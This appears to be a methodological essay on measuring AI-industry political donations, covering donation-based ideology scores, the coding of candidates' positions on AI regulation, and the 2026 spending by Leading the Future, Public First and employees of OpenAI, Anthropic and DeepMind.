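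Statisticians call this repeated averaging reciprocal averaging, and it leads to the same answer as correspondence analysis, the technique behind Bonica's published CFscores. Correspondence analysis takes a table of amounts and finds the row and column scores that are most strongly correlated with each other, giving more weight to cells with larger amounts. In matrix form, one round of averaging turns the candidates' scores δ into C⁻¹WᵀR⁻¹Wδ, where W is the table of gifts, R holds each donor's total on its diagonal and C holds each candidate's total. The final scores are the ones that this operation shrinks without rearranging. (There is also a useless solution, in which everyone has the same score, and subtracting the mean removes it.)

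The resulting scale depends on everyone in the table, so an investigator can't run the method on AI donors alone and expect the usual left-right scale. The scores for congressional candidates on Bonica's data page stop at the 2018 elections, but the page also provides code that someone could apply to the full set of filings for 2025-2026.

### Reading one donor's score

Suppose a donor gives $3,000 to a candidate at -1.0 and $1,000 to a candidate at +0.6. The donor's score is (3,000 × -1.0 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = -0.6. This donor looks like a fairly liberal person who made one gift across party lines.

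Another donor gives $2,000 to a candidate at -1.0 and $2,000 to a candidate at +1.0. The average is 0. But a donor who gives $2,000 each to candidates at -0.1 and +0.1 also scores 0, although that donor chose two centrists and the other chose none. The money-weighted standard deviation of the recipients' scores tells these two donors apart:

sᵢ = √[Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(δⱼ - θᵢ)² / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ]

The spread of recipients' scores is 1.0 for the donor who gave to both wings and 0.1 for the centrist. For the donor at -0.6 it is about 0.69, which is large enough to suggest that -0.6 poorly describes the people that donor supports. It makes sense to report the spread and the number of recipients with every score.

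A donor with only one recipient always has the same score as that recipient and a spread of zero. If Sam Altman's gift to Senator Mark Warner were his only one on record, Altman's score would equal Warner's, and the zero spread would make it look precise even though it was based on a single gift.

Averaging also makes donors look more moderate than they are, because a donor's score can never be more extreme than that of their most extreme recipient. Bonica (2016), in *Inferring Roll Call Estimates of Ideology from Campaign Contributions*, corrects for this using the many politicians who both raise and donate money. Each has one score as a candidate and another as a donor, and the gap between the two shows how far averaging has moved donors towards the middle.

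Gifts to super PACs are harder to interpret. DIME includes super PACs as recipients and bases each recipient's score on its donors. Leading the Future's score would therefore depend heavily on what else its few large donors had funded, and only indirectly on the candidates it supported. Gifts that large would also dominate the donors' own scores. The Brockmans, for example, gave about as much to MAGA Inc. as to Leading the Future. If Leading the Future hypothetically scored 0 and MAGA Inc. +1.0, the couple would score +0.5. That might suggest that they favor moderate Republicans, even though they may never have meant to support them. For donors like these, a separate score based only on gifts to candidates is worth calculating, even if it covers a tiny part of the money.

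### Predicting how candidates vote

Critics have questioned whether CFscores measure much besides party. Members of Congress provide a good test because their recorded votes produce a separate set of ideal points, DW-NOMINATE. Chris Tausanovitch and Christopher Warshaw compared CFscores and several other measures with DW-NOMINATE. They found that most of the measures could sort legislators by party but were less successful at distinguishing members of the same party, and they doubted that such measures could predict how new candidates would vote.

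Bonica's own figures support the criticism of the original scores. Across all legislators, CFscores correlate with DW-NOMINATE scores at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within the parties, the correlation falls to 0.52 for Democrats and 0.68 for Republicans. Squaring these correlations shows that CFscores account for 27 percent of the variation in DW-NOMINATE scores among Democrats and 46 percent among Republicans.

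The method's arithmetic helps explain this. If Donor 2 in the example above had given only to A, no donor would connect the Democrat with the Republicans. The starting scores of -1, +1 and +1 would then never change, however often the method repeated its steps, and B and C would have identical scores. Some real donors give to both parties, but the fewer who do, the more the main dimension resembles a party label.

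Bonica responded by switching to supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. Ordinary CFscores are unsupervised, meaning that they are based on whatever dimension best explains the pattern of gifts, with no outside target. Bonica trained the program on 1,718 federal candidates who had served in Congress and had DW-NOMINATE scores. It learned which donors' gifts were associated with which voting records, then estimated scores for candidates it had not seen.

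A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, worked best. It used the gifts of about 64,000 donors who had each given to at least 15 of these candidates, a summary of gifts from less active donors, and the candidate's party, home state and gender. Bonica tested it by repeatedly hiding the scores of a tenth of the candidates, training it on the others and comparing its estimates with the hidden scores. A committee that supports the Blue Dogs, a group of moderate Democrats, was one of the most informative donors.

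The table gives his results for 1979-2014. The last column shows how often each measure correctly predicts a House member's vote.

| Measure | Correlation with DW-NOMINATE, Democrats | Correlation with DW-NOMINATE, Republicans | House votes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party alone | | | 87.0% |
| CFscores | 0.52 | 0.68 | 88.3% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Votes in first two years | 0.87 | 0.84 | 89.2% |
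| DW-NOMINATE itself | | | 90.0% |

The random forest is clearly better than the original CFscores, and within parties it is nearly as good as two years of actual votes. It also worked when Bonica used only money candidates had raised before entering Congress, with correlations of 0.81 for Democrats and 0.84 for Republicans. Some of its largest errors involved politicians like Ben Nighthorse Campbell, who won office as a Democrat and later became a Republican.

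The last column shows how little the scores improve on party alone. Someone who knows only a House member's party can predict 87 percent of votes, and even DW-NOMINATE adds just three percentage points. CFscores provide a little over two fifths of that improvement, and the random forest provides four fifths. The test also covers only candidates who eventually won, since losers have no votes in Congress to compare with their scores.

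Ten years later, researchers still find that different measures of candidates' ideology agree only weakly within parties. Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026), in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, propose combining several of them. Their method finds a set of positions that preserves, as closely as possible, the distances between candidates on each existing scale. It also reduces a risk of circularity in studies of donors. If an investigator uses donations to decide who is a moderate, and then asks whether a company's money favours moderates, the answer partly reflects how the scores were built.

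### Predicting what donors believe

Scores that predict how politicians vote may still measure donors' ideology poorly. Hill and Huber tested this by matching respondents to a large 2012 survey with their donation records in DIME. Of 45,221 registered voters, 4,432 had made a recorded donation. Hill and Huber placed each donor on a scale based on answers to policy questions, then compared that position with the donor's CFscore.

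The two measures both separated Republicans from Democrats, but they agreed much less within each party, with a correlation of 0.42 among Republicans and 0.22 among Democrats. The Republican figure depended on a small number of self-identified Republicans who gave like Democrats. When Hill and Huber looked only at Republicans with conservative CFscores, the correlation dropped to 0.17. Among Democrats with liberal CFscores, it was 0.10.

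Bonica had several objections to an earlier draft of the study. Most of the donor scores in that draft were based on a single donation, often to a presidential candidate, so members of the same party tended to have scores close to their nominee's. The survey company had also added random noise to the scores to protect respondents' privacy, which would weaken any correlation. He argued, too, that the study's policy scale barely improved on party as a measure of policy views, so it couldn't show whether CFscores did. The scale correctly predicted 78.1 percent of donors' answers to a separate set of policy questions, compared with 77.6 percent for party alone and 81.3 percent for the best single scale he could construct.

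Hill and Huber addressed some of this in the published study by using scores based on donors' cumulative giving and checking whether the relationship was stronger for people who had given more often. It was not, except possibly among Republicans who had made at least five donations. The scores still contained the added noise, though, and the objection to the policy scale is serious.

In *Are Donation-Based Measures of Ideology Valid Predictors of Individual-Level Policy Preferences?*, Bonica (2019) returned to the question with a wider set of survey items. He found that donation scores predicted donors' views on many issues and could distinguish between donors of the same party. The scores improved on party as a predictor about as much as scores based on roll-call votes do for legislators, and Bonica considers the dispute resolved.

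Bonica's case is strongest for people with long records of giving. In the 2016 paper, he looked at candidates who had personally donated to at least five others. Scores based on those donations had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' own voting records. Within parties, the correlation was more than 0.50 for Democrats and 0.60 for Republicans. But politicians know each other's views far better than most donors do, and Bonica accepts that the result may not extend to people who give only once.

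An ideology score for an AI company founder with decades of gifts to many candidates deserves some trust, but a score for an engineer who gave to one campaign in 2026 mostly identifies a party. The average for a company's whole staff will be more stable than any one employee's score, but averaging won't remove an error that shifts everyone's scores in the same direction.

### Company leaders and their PACs

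Corporate PACs fit the spatial assumption much less well than individuals do. Barber (2016), in *Donation Motivations*, found dramatic differences between their patterns of giving. A PAC that gives to incumbents of both parties would have an ordinary CFscore near zero, which readers could easily mistake for moderation.

Bonica (2013), in *Ideology and Interests in the Political Marketplace*, handles the problem by adding non-ideological factors that are known to affect PAC giving. He applies a version of this model in Bonica (2016), in *Avenues of influence*, where the expected size of a gift, λ, from donor i to candidate j is roughly:

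log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + γⱼ - τᵢ(θᵢ - δⱼ)² + βᵢXⱼ

The first two terms allow for generous donors and popular candidates. The third reduces the expected gift as the ideological distance between donor and candidate grows. The last covers the candidate's usefulness, where X records whether the candidate is an incumbent, belongs to the majority party, chairs a committee or holds a safe seat. A PAC that gives to powerful people regardless of their views will have a large β, so those gifts no longer push its estimated ideology toward the political centre.

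Bonica then compared a version that used only ideological distance with one that used only the candidate's usefulness. Usefulness better explained the giving of 680 of the 1,193 corporate PACs, ideology better explained that of 111, and the comparison was inconclusive for 402. But among directors and chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, ideology was the better explanation for 397 and usefulness for 27, with 366 inconclusive.

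The leaders were also more loyal to their parties. In a typical election, over three quarters of their money came from people who had previously given at least 90 percent of their donations to one party, compared with 2 or 3 percent of PAC money. After Democrats won control of Congress in the 2006 elections, corporate PACs went from giving Republicans 65 percent of their money to splitting it about evenly between the parties, while the leaders gave Republicans a larger share than before.

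Most of the 30 largest companies had both liberals and conservatives on their boards, although oil, gas and coal boards leaned right. When Bonica added up the gifts of each company's directors, the totals looked much like those of a corporate PAC, even though most directors gave almost entirely to one party. A company total near the middle can therefore come from a PAC that courts both parties or from directors who support opposing parties. This is another reason to report staff, executive and company money separately.

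Bonica suggests that divided boards may explain why large companies spent so little on elections after Citizens United. Directors who can't agree on a candidate can still agree to spend money on lobbying. He couldn't test the idea properly because so few large public companies had united boards. But the three corporations that spent the most on independent expenditures in 2012 were all private firms, each controlled by a major Republican donor. Andreessen Horowitz, whose two founders gave the same amount to the same super PAC, looks more like those firms than like a typical Fortune 500 company.

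These findings make a leader's personal gifts better evidence of ideology than a PAC's gifts, but they do not rule out the business motives suggested by Teso's study. Bonica's data also end in 2012, before most of today's leading AI developers existed. Anthropic's PAC, which planned to support candidates of both parties, may give like the older corporate PACs, in which case its CFscore will be weak evidence of what the company believes.

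### AI policy on a left-right scale

Even a perfectly accurate ideology score might reveal nothing about a donor's views on AI. A left-right scale summarizes many issues, and the issues that come up most often influence it most. Bonica points out that an issue voted on a hundred times will shape a vote-based scale far more than one voted on once or never. His supervised scores have the same limitation because they are trained on past votes.

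To show how much this matters, Bonica combined the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings of members of Congress on economic policy with the abortion rights group NARAL's ratings of them on abortion. He made four versions of the combined scale, giving the economic ratings 100, 75, 25 or 0 percent of the weight.

Reducing the economic share from 100 to 75 percent made little difference, with the two scales correlating at 0.97. But the purely economic and purely abortion-based scales correlated at 0.70 overall, and at only 0.43 among Democrats and 0.37 among Republicans. A Republican who looks moderate on one of these scales may well be near the party's right wing on the other.

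AI regulation is a small and recent issue that divides both parties, and it carries very little weight on existing scales. One donor could give equal amounts to a Democrat at -0.9 and a Republican at +0.9 who both want federal law to override state AI laws. Another could give equal amounts to a Democrat and a Republican with the same scores who both want to keep the state laws. Both donors would have a score of 0 and a spread of 0.9, even though they are on opposite sides of the dispute between Leading the Future and Public First. Correspondence analysis can extract additional dimensions, but AI would dominate one of them only if disagreements about AI shaped a considerable share of all political giving.

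This problem is likely to be severe for technology founders. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed nearly 700 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. Three quarters had supported Hillary Clinton for president and 9 percent Donald Trump. The respondents were about as liberal as Democratic donors on social issues, and 83 percent favoured higher taxes on people earning over $1 million.

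Technology entrepreneurs were close to Republican donors on regulation. About 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers and that the government should make it easier, while most Democratic donors wanted to make it harder. About 70 percent opposed regulating the ride-hailing company Uber as strictly as taxis. Technology entrepreneurs were the only group Broockman and colleagues surveyed whose average support for redistribution was not a good guide to its average support for regulation.

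A donation-based score would probably have put most of these founders on the left, because that is where their money went. Using it to predict their views on regulation would have given the wrong answer for many of them. The survey was done long before the fight over state AI laws, and many technology leaders have since moved towards Trump, so its percentages may no longer hold. It also included very few questions about specific technologies. But it shows that general ideology can be a poor guide to views on regulation in the industry that now funds the AI networks.

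An investigator therefore needs a separate measure of where each recipient stands on AI. The ideology score can still help check the results. If a donor's recipients mostly support preemption, but nearly all are conservative Republicans and the donor has given to such candidates for twenty years, AI may have had nothing to do with the choice. If a lifelong Democrat gave to the same recipients, the choice would be much harder to explain without AI.

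## Measuring where the money stands on AI regulation

A left-right score reveals little about views on AI, so an investigator needs a measure built for that issue. The usual method is recipient coding, which means classifying each candidate or committee by its position on AI regulation and then adding up the money given to each side. The classification takes judgement, and people who track AI money have put the same committees on opposite sides.

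### Coding the recipients

Coders need a question precise enough for two people to answer it the same way. Drawing on the dispute over state laws, they can ask whether a candidate would vote to override state AI laws without stronger federal safeguards in their place. Candidates who would refuse are coded +1, for pro-regulation, and those who would agree are coded -1, for the industry side (a rough name, since Anthropic is part of the industry too). Candidates whose position nobody can establish get no code. This question is better than asking whether a candidate supports AI regulation, because both networks say they want national rules. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the differences between the networks as far more nuanced than "pro" or "anti".

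Votes are good evidence of politicians' positions on AI, but Congress has held few, and some don't help distinguish those positions. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it.

Writing or sponsoring a bill is usually more revealing, and state bills count. Alex Bores wrote New York's RAISE Act. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who ran for Congress in San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which OpenAI's leaders publicly opposed. Both are easy to score as +1.

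For many challengers, statements are the only evidence, and their dates matter. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, reports that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. A candidate who makes a pledge after reading that warning may only be trying to avoid that opposition. A position that a candidate adopts after receiving a gift also cannot explain why the donor gave it. Coders should therefore rely on what candidates did and said before they received the money.

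Political scientists have coded candidates' words before. Meisels collected the platforms that House primary candidates posted on their websites from 2016 to 2022 and matched them to contributions from groups devoted to nine issues, including guns, abortion and the environment. Meisels tested whether candidates get more money from groups that share their campaign priorities, after accounting for each candidate's overall appeal that year and each issue's overall funding. AI was not one of the nine issues, but coders could use candidates' 2026 websites as a public source on those with no legislative voting record.

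A computer might do some of this work. A working paper by Zhao Li and Adam Bonica, listed as inactive on Li's curriculum vitae (Li 2024), uses supervised learning to infer candidates' positions on specific issues from their contributions. Bonica's random forest takes the same approach to overall voting records. A version for AI regulation would have few politicians with a clear record to learn from. It would also be circular, as donation-based ideology scores can be.

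For now, people have to do the coding, and two of them should code every candidate separately. Their files should leave out who funded each candidate, because a coder who knows that Leading the Future paid for someone's advertisements will be tempted to guess. The coders can then measure how far they agree. The raw percentage is too generous, since two people who put most candidates on the same side will often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

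κ = (pₒ - pₑ) / (1 - pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of candidates on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they agree on 40 of 50 candidates, and each codes 60 percent as pro-regulation, 20 percent as industry and 20 percent as unclear. They would agree by chance on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44 percent. Kappa is then (0.80 - 0.44) / 0.56, or 0.64, which is tolerable but not impressive. The ten disagreements are worth publishing, because readers will probably argue about the same candidates.

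Coders cannot always determine where a recipient stands on AI regulation. *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates generally. According to a list Transformer compiled by June 2026, six Google executives and senior engineers gave a combined $18,500 to Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. The records don't show whether AI was a factor in either choice.

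It is best to report unclear money as its own category and show how much it could change the result. Brown's gift and Amodei's $1 million for Public First are an example. If a coder marks Brown's gift as unclear, all the classified money from these two founders is pro-regulation. If the coder instead treats any gift that helps elect Republican senators as support for preemption, the pro-regulation share falls to 80 percent.

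### Money spent against a candidate

Super PACs often spend money to defeat people, and that money needs the opposite sign. A committee's position can be calculated from its spending as:

position = Σⱼ eⱼsⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ eⱼ

In this formula, eⱼ is the amount the committee spent on candidate j, cⱼ is the candidate's code, and sⱼ is +1 if the committee supported the candidate and -1 if it opposed them. Both sums exclude candidates without a code.

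Suppose a committee spends $6 million against a pro-regulation candidate, $3 million for a candidate on the industry side and $1 million for another pro-regulation candidate. Its position is (-6 - 3 + 1) / 10, or -0.8. Ignoring the attack spending would give -0.5. Counting it as support for its target would give +0.4, which would wrongly place the committee on the pro-regulation side.

Attacks make up a large share of Leading the Future's spending. Tech Influence Watch's *Networks*, in a count from before the general election campaign, shows that the network spent $6.2 million against Democrats, about a third of its $18.1 million total. Nearly all of the $6.2 million was spent against Bores, based on the $6 million that Mission Local reports. The Public First network had spent only $98,000 against anyone.

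Attacks are harder to interpret when the opponent holds the same views as the target. Bores lost his primary to Lasher, who then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future's spending still shows whom it wanted to punish, but not that it expected a friendlier vote in Congress from the winner. Coding the AI positions of both the target and the main opponent identifies such cases, because the gap between their positions is zero.

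The same check applies to the safety side. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC backed by tech workers, campaigned against candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). Some Democrats objected that attacking members of their party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI (Curi, *AI safety money floods into political races*, 2026). If they are right, spending that looks pro-regulation when coders consider only its target could make regulation less likely.

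### One committee, opposite labels

Published trackers save investigators a lot of classification work, but their labels can determine the result. Tech Influence Watch's *Beneficiaries* describes Public First as a super PAC that "supports pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates". It uses nearly the same words for the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. Defending Our Values has exactly the same label as American Mission, which belongs to Leading the Future. Transformer, by contrast, labels Public First's spending "pro-safety" and Leading the Future's "pro-innovation".

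News reports add more labels. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) uses "pro-AI" for Leading the Future, while *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) uses "AI regulation advocate" for Public First.

These choices greatly affect the totals. Tech Influence Watch lists $75.4 million from AI industry sources to Leading the Future and American Mission, and $24.3 million to Public First's three super PACs. It classifies all $99.7 million as going to groups that back pro-industry candidates, while Transformer's labels count 24 percent of the same money as pro-safety.

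The effect is even clearer among Anthropic's employees. Excluding gifts to the company's own PAC, employees other than Amodei gave about $3.9 million to recipients that Transformer tracks, and $2.4 million of that went to the three Public First super PACs. Those gifts, about 60 percent of the total, count as pro-industry under one set of labels and pro-safety under the other.

Tech Influence Watch probably bases its label on the source of the money. Its page on networks names Anthropic as the chief funder of Public First's network, which "claims to be pushing for stronger AI regulation". White has also written that the AI industry is "fighting amongst itself", and told NPR that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

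All of that may be true, and it would justify calling Public First industry-funded. But the label "pro-artificial intelligence industry" describes the candidates, and the network's main candidate was Bores, whom the industry's largest super PAC spent millions to defeat. The label therefore misrepresents Public First's position on AI regulation. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* has a similar problem. It records whether "the industry's preferred outcome" occurred in each race, but the industry had no single preference in races where AI donors backed opposing outcomes.

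Another tracker, Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), avoids judging motives by classifying each group according to what it has said about federal and state AI regulation. This method is easy to apply consistently, but unsuitable for checking whether a donor's money matches the donor's words. If the tracker classifies Leading the Future's money by the group's own statements, the two will match automatically.

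Campaign finance reformers don't always need to classify donations by their position on AI regulation. Campaign Legal Center groups OpenAI, Anthropic, and their leaders and investors as "Big AI", which makes sense for a report about how much a few rich donors can spend. But the combined figure doesn't separate money for stricter rules from money for weaker ones, so it can't be evidence that the donors wanted weaker rules.

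### What the staff gave

Coding matters most for employees' gifts, because the totals are small enough for a few coding decisions to change them. The main published counts cover different periods and recipients, so they are not directly comparable.

| Donors | Period ends | Amount | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | March 2026 | Over $880,000 in 302 gifts | Transformer |
| OpenAI staff | March 2026 | Over $300,000 in 162 gifts | Transformer |
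| OpenAI staff, except Brockman | June 2026 | About $584,000 to four pro-regulation recipients | Mission Local |
| Google DeepMind staff | June 2026 | At least $320,000 | Mission Local |
| Anthropic staff, except Amodei | October 2026 | About $3.9 million, leaving out the company's PAC | Transformer |

At Anthropic, the average donor had given more than $12,500 by the end of March, which implies about 70 donors. The median was $6,500, and the three largest donors had given over $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000. Transformer found that Bores and Wiener were the top recipients, but together they had received about a third of the money. The remaining donations need to be classified before they can be counted as pro-regulation.

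Much larger gifts arrived in the following months. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, an article for Mission Local, that five employees gave a combined $2.2 million to Public First. By June, 45 Anthropic employees had also given to Bores's campaign, and 34 had given about $200,000 to Wiener's. But in the October records, super PAC gifts from five people (Peter Lofgren, Daniel Ziegler, Jan Leike, Shauna Kravec and Nicholas Joseph) account for 80 percent of the $3.9 million total.

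Federal records miss some of the staff's political giving. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports gifts to state candidates and committees while lawmakers were considering new AI safety rules.

OpenAI's largest donor after Brockman is Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on ways to reduce AI's harms to society. Cerón Uribe gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, the super PAC that supported Bores. A colleague, Gabriel Wu, gave Guardrails Alliance $5,000. Their gifts to Guardrails Alliance make up the $205,000 in Mission Local's count. By mid-July, the group said seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, according to Fearn, though the newer gifts had not yet appeared in federal filings.

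Dream NYC received money from both companies. Ziegler's $790,000 and Cerón Uribe's gift together equal 40 percent of the roughly $2.48 million the group spent on Bores.

Employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gave at least $320,000, including $250,000 from software engineer Kate Woolverton to Public First. Four DeepMind employees gave Wiener a total of about $19,000. Across Google, engineers and researchers supplied most of the money for Bores and Wiener, while gifts to Ricketts came from people near the top of the company, including its vice president for government affairs.

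### Dollars or people

OpenAI shows how much the choice of weights can matter. Going by Mission Local's figures, Brockman gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future. Other employees gave $86,000 to Bores, $93,000 to Wiener, $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance and $200,000 to Dream NYC, a total of $584,000. The dollar-weighted share, which is the fraction of the classified money on one side, is:

12.5 / (12.5 + 0.584) = 0.955

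So about 96 percent of the money was on the industry side.

The donor-weighted share counts each person once, regardless of how much they gave. Sixteen employees gave to Bores, 17 to Wiener, two to Guardrails Alliance and one to Dream NYC. That makes 36 people if each gave to only one recipient, and 17 if everyone who gave to the others also gave to Wiener. Even in the second case, the pro-regulation side has 17 of the 18 donors, or 94 percent.

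The actual number lies between those limits. Cerón Uribe gave to all four recipients, and an early list from Transformer has six other people, including Wu, who gave to both Bores and Wiener. Removing these repeats lowers the maximum to about 26.

| Measure | Industry side | Pro-regulation side |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 96% | 4% |
| Dollars, with Anna Brockman's gift | 98% | 2% |
| Donors | At most 6% | At least 94% |
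| Donors, with Anna Brockman | At most 11% | At least 89% |
| Direct gifts to Bores and Wiener alone | 0% | 100% |

The dollar share measures influence by showing which side gained more from the money of people at OpenAI. A candidate about to face many attack advertisements should care about that figure. The donor share better shows whether employees who gave money agreed with their president, Brockman, and clearly they did not. Neither figure establishes what OpenAI itself wants, which also depends on whether Brockman's gift counts as the company's.

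Weighting by dollars can also mislead about the employees. Cerón Uribe's two super PAC gifts make up 68 percent of the staff money, so a dollar total for "the staff" mostly reflects one engineer's giving.

Senator Mark Warner, who sponsored the Secure A.I. Development Act, is hard to code. He received $18,000 from OpenAI employees and another $7,000 from Altman. Coding him as pro-regulation would reduce the industry's share of the dollars only from 96 to 95 percent, but it would also put Altman on the pro-regulation side, and one gift to a sitting senator is weak evidence for that. Reporting the result with and without Warner is better than arguing over how to code him.

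The two measures give similar results for Anthropic because Amodei and the employees gave to the same side. The choice of weights matters when the biggest donors give to a different side from the other donors.

### The people who give

The 94 percent figure for OpenAI covers only donors, so it doesn't show what share of the company's employees favour stronger regulation. OpenAI employs thousands of people, and at most a few dozen appear in these counts. They can afford to give, as pay packages at AI companies are often in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars and sometimes in the millions, according to Transformer.

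Many of the largest donors at OpenAI also appear to work on AI safety. Two more Guardrails Alliance donors, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, are alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to Fearn, Cerón Uribe told Wired that without binding rules for AI companies, four years of work on safety might come to nothing. OpenAI employees in other roles, such as software sales, may see things differently.

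Zhao Li told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees "are not blindly following what their employers are doing", but described the donors as a subset of workers with strong opinions, money to give and, presumably, job security. Li's comments support a claim of dissent inside OpenAI but leave open how widespread it is.

The lack of donations to the industry side is especially hard to interpret. An engineer who agrees with Brockman has little reason to add $3,500 to his $12.5 million, while one who disagrees may feel that somebody has to counter it. Employees with pro-industry views might also not want colleagues to find their names in a public database. Any of these would make the donors look more united than the staff as a whole.

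Researchers can sometimes correct for such gaps with survey data. In *Toward an Ideological Common Space*, the political scientist Seth Warner estimated ideology scores for people who had never donated by comparing their policy views with those of donors. Doing the same for OpenAI would require surveying a broad sample of its employees about AI policy.

The donors are also connected to each other. Transformer suggests that the scale of giving at Anthropic and OpenAI may partly reflect effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use their money and effort where they expect to do the most good. Many of its followers consider advanced AI one of the world's most important risks, and some joined AI companies for that reason. On LessWrong, an online forum popular in these circles, users posted several public threads urging readers to support candidates who had Anthropic employees among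 their heavy donors, including Bores and Wiener.

Both candidates also received money from people at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, which work on AI safety, and at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that funds such work. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main donor. Curi reports that the philanthropy has close ties to many top AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

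These connections make the number of donors weaker evidence, though they don't make the donors' beliefs any less sincere. If 20 people with the same friends and reading habits give to the same two candidates, we learn less than if 20 strangers had each decided to do so separately. OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees are also harder to treat as independent samples, since some of the donors moved from one company to the other. Leike, for example, left OpenAI after expressing concern that it prioritized "shiny products" over safety.

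A donor also may not share the detailed position that a coder assigns to the recipient. Donors told Curi that specific policies were not their main motive and that they feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence about AI. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. But Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later resigned from DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, gave to Wiener partly because no US law required AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government.

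## Telling a bid for access from conviction

Coding shows which side of the AI dispute a donation helped, but not why the donor gave. A donor seeking access wants to be heard by whoever holds power, whatever that person's views, while a donor acting from conviction wants to elect people who agree with them, on one issue or in general. Sam Altman gave to Senator Mark Warner, a sponsor of AI regulation. Altman may share Warner's wish to regulate AI, or may only want a hearing from a senator who works on the subject.

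### What each motive predicts

A donor who wants access has to back people who will be in office next year. Such donors favour incumbents and other near-certain winners, along with the members and chairs of the committees that write rules for their industry. They also favour the majority party, so their money should move when the majority changes. Funding a challenger is risky, because the incumbent will probably win and remember who funded the challenger.

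A donor with convictions wants to change who holds office. Giving to a candidate who is sure to win does little to achieve that, so more of the donor's money should go to close races, including to challengers. The recipients should have similar views, their committee posts should matter less to the donor, and the donor should keep supporting them after their party loses power.

Bombardini and Trebbi list three ways contributions could affect policy. They can help a politician with a given platform win, which is what a conviction donor hopes for. They can lead candidates to change their platforms to attract money. And they can influence officials already in power, by winning the donor a hearing, by buying a favour outright, or by showing through the size of the gift how much the donor cares about an issue.

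Giving meant to change candidates' platforms fits neither model well. Molly White described something close to it when she told NPR that a major purpose of the AI spending was to send other candidates a message. Bombardini and Trebbi knew of no research specifically showing that contributions change platforms. A super PAC that tried this would probably spend a lot against one prominent opponent, as Leading the Future did against Alex Bores, and care less about which other candidate won the seat.

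The two motives also overlap. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of an oil company's PAC whose donation to a Republican could be ideological, self-interested or both.

### Evidence from other industries

Committee posts are a good way to tell the motives apart. A legislator who joins a committee that oversees an industry becomes more useful to firms in it, but presumably keeps the same general ideology. Bombardini and Trebbi consider it well established that corporate PACs give more to politicians on powerful committees, especially committees that oversee the company's business. They cite Fouirnaies and Hall, and Powell and Grimmer, among others.

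Teso used the same test and found that company leaders give 11 percent more to members of Congress who join relevant committees. Teso identified the committees relevant to each company from its lobbying reports. These donors matter because directors and top executives supply 19 percent of all federal campaign donations.

If a company's leaders would otherwise have given a member $100,000, they give about $111,000 after the member joins the committee, so roughly a tenth of the new total is a response to the appointment. The rest doesn't necessarily reflect conviction, because the member may already have been useful to the company in other ways.

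Stuckatz (2022) found that about 21 percent of executives' donations went to candidates their company's PAC also supported, compared with 13 percent for other employees. Both groups' giving closely followed the PAC's over time. Some of this overlap may reflect people choosing employers whose politics they like. But Gordon, Hafer and Landa had earlier found that executives whose pay depended on profits gave more than those on fixed salaries, which is harder to explain by shared politics. That finding is relevant to AI founders because they hold much of their wealth in company shares.

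Other evidence supports conviction, including Michael Barber's survey of donors to senators and Adam Bonica's comparison of how much ideology and a politician's usefulness matter in donations by Fortune 500 leaders. These findings are compatible with the evidence for access, because a lifelong Republican executive may give almost entirely to Republicans and still choose the ones on committees that matter to the company.

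Researchers have also asked whether access is worth buying. Akey (2015) compared companies that had donated to narrow winners in off-cycle congressional elections with those that had donated to narrow losers. Chance largely decides such races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Shareholders in companies that had backed winners earned about 3 percent more than expected. Brogaard, Denes and Duchin (2021) found that donors got worse results when renegotiating government contracts after a politician they had supported unexpectedly left office. Fan and Zhou (2023) found that companies lost market power, relative to others, when politicians they had funded lost committee seats.

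These results suggest that a company benefits from having a friend in office, but not that its donation created the friendship, since it may donate to politicians who already favour it. The studies also rely largely on public companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still preparing to list their shares in September 2026.

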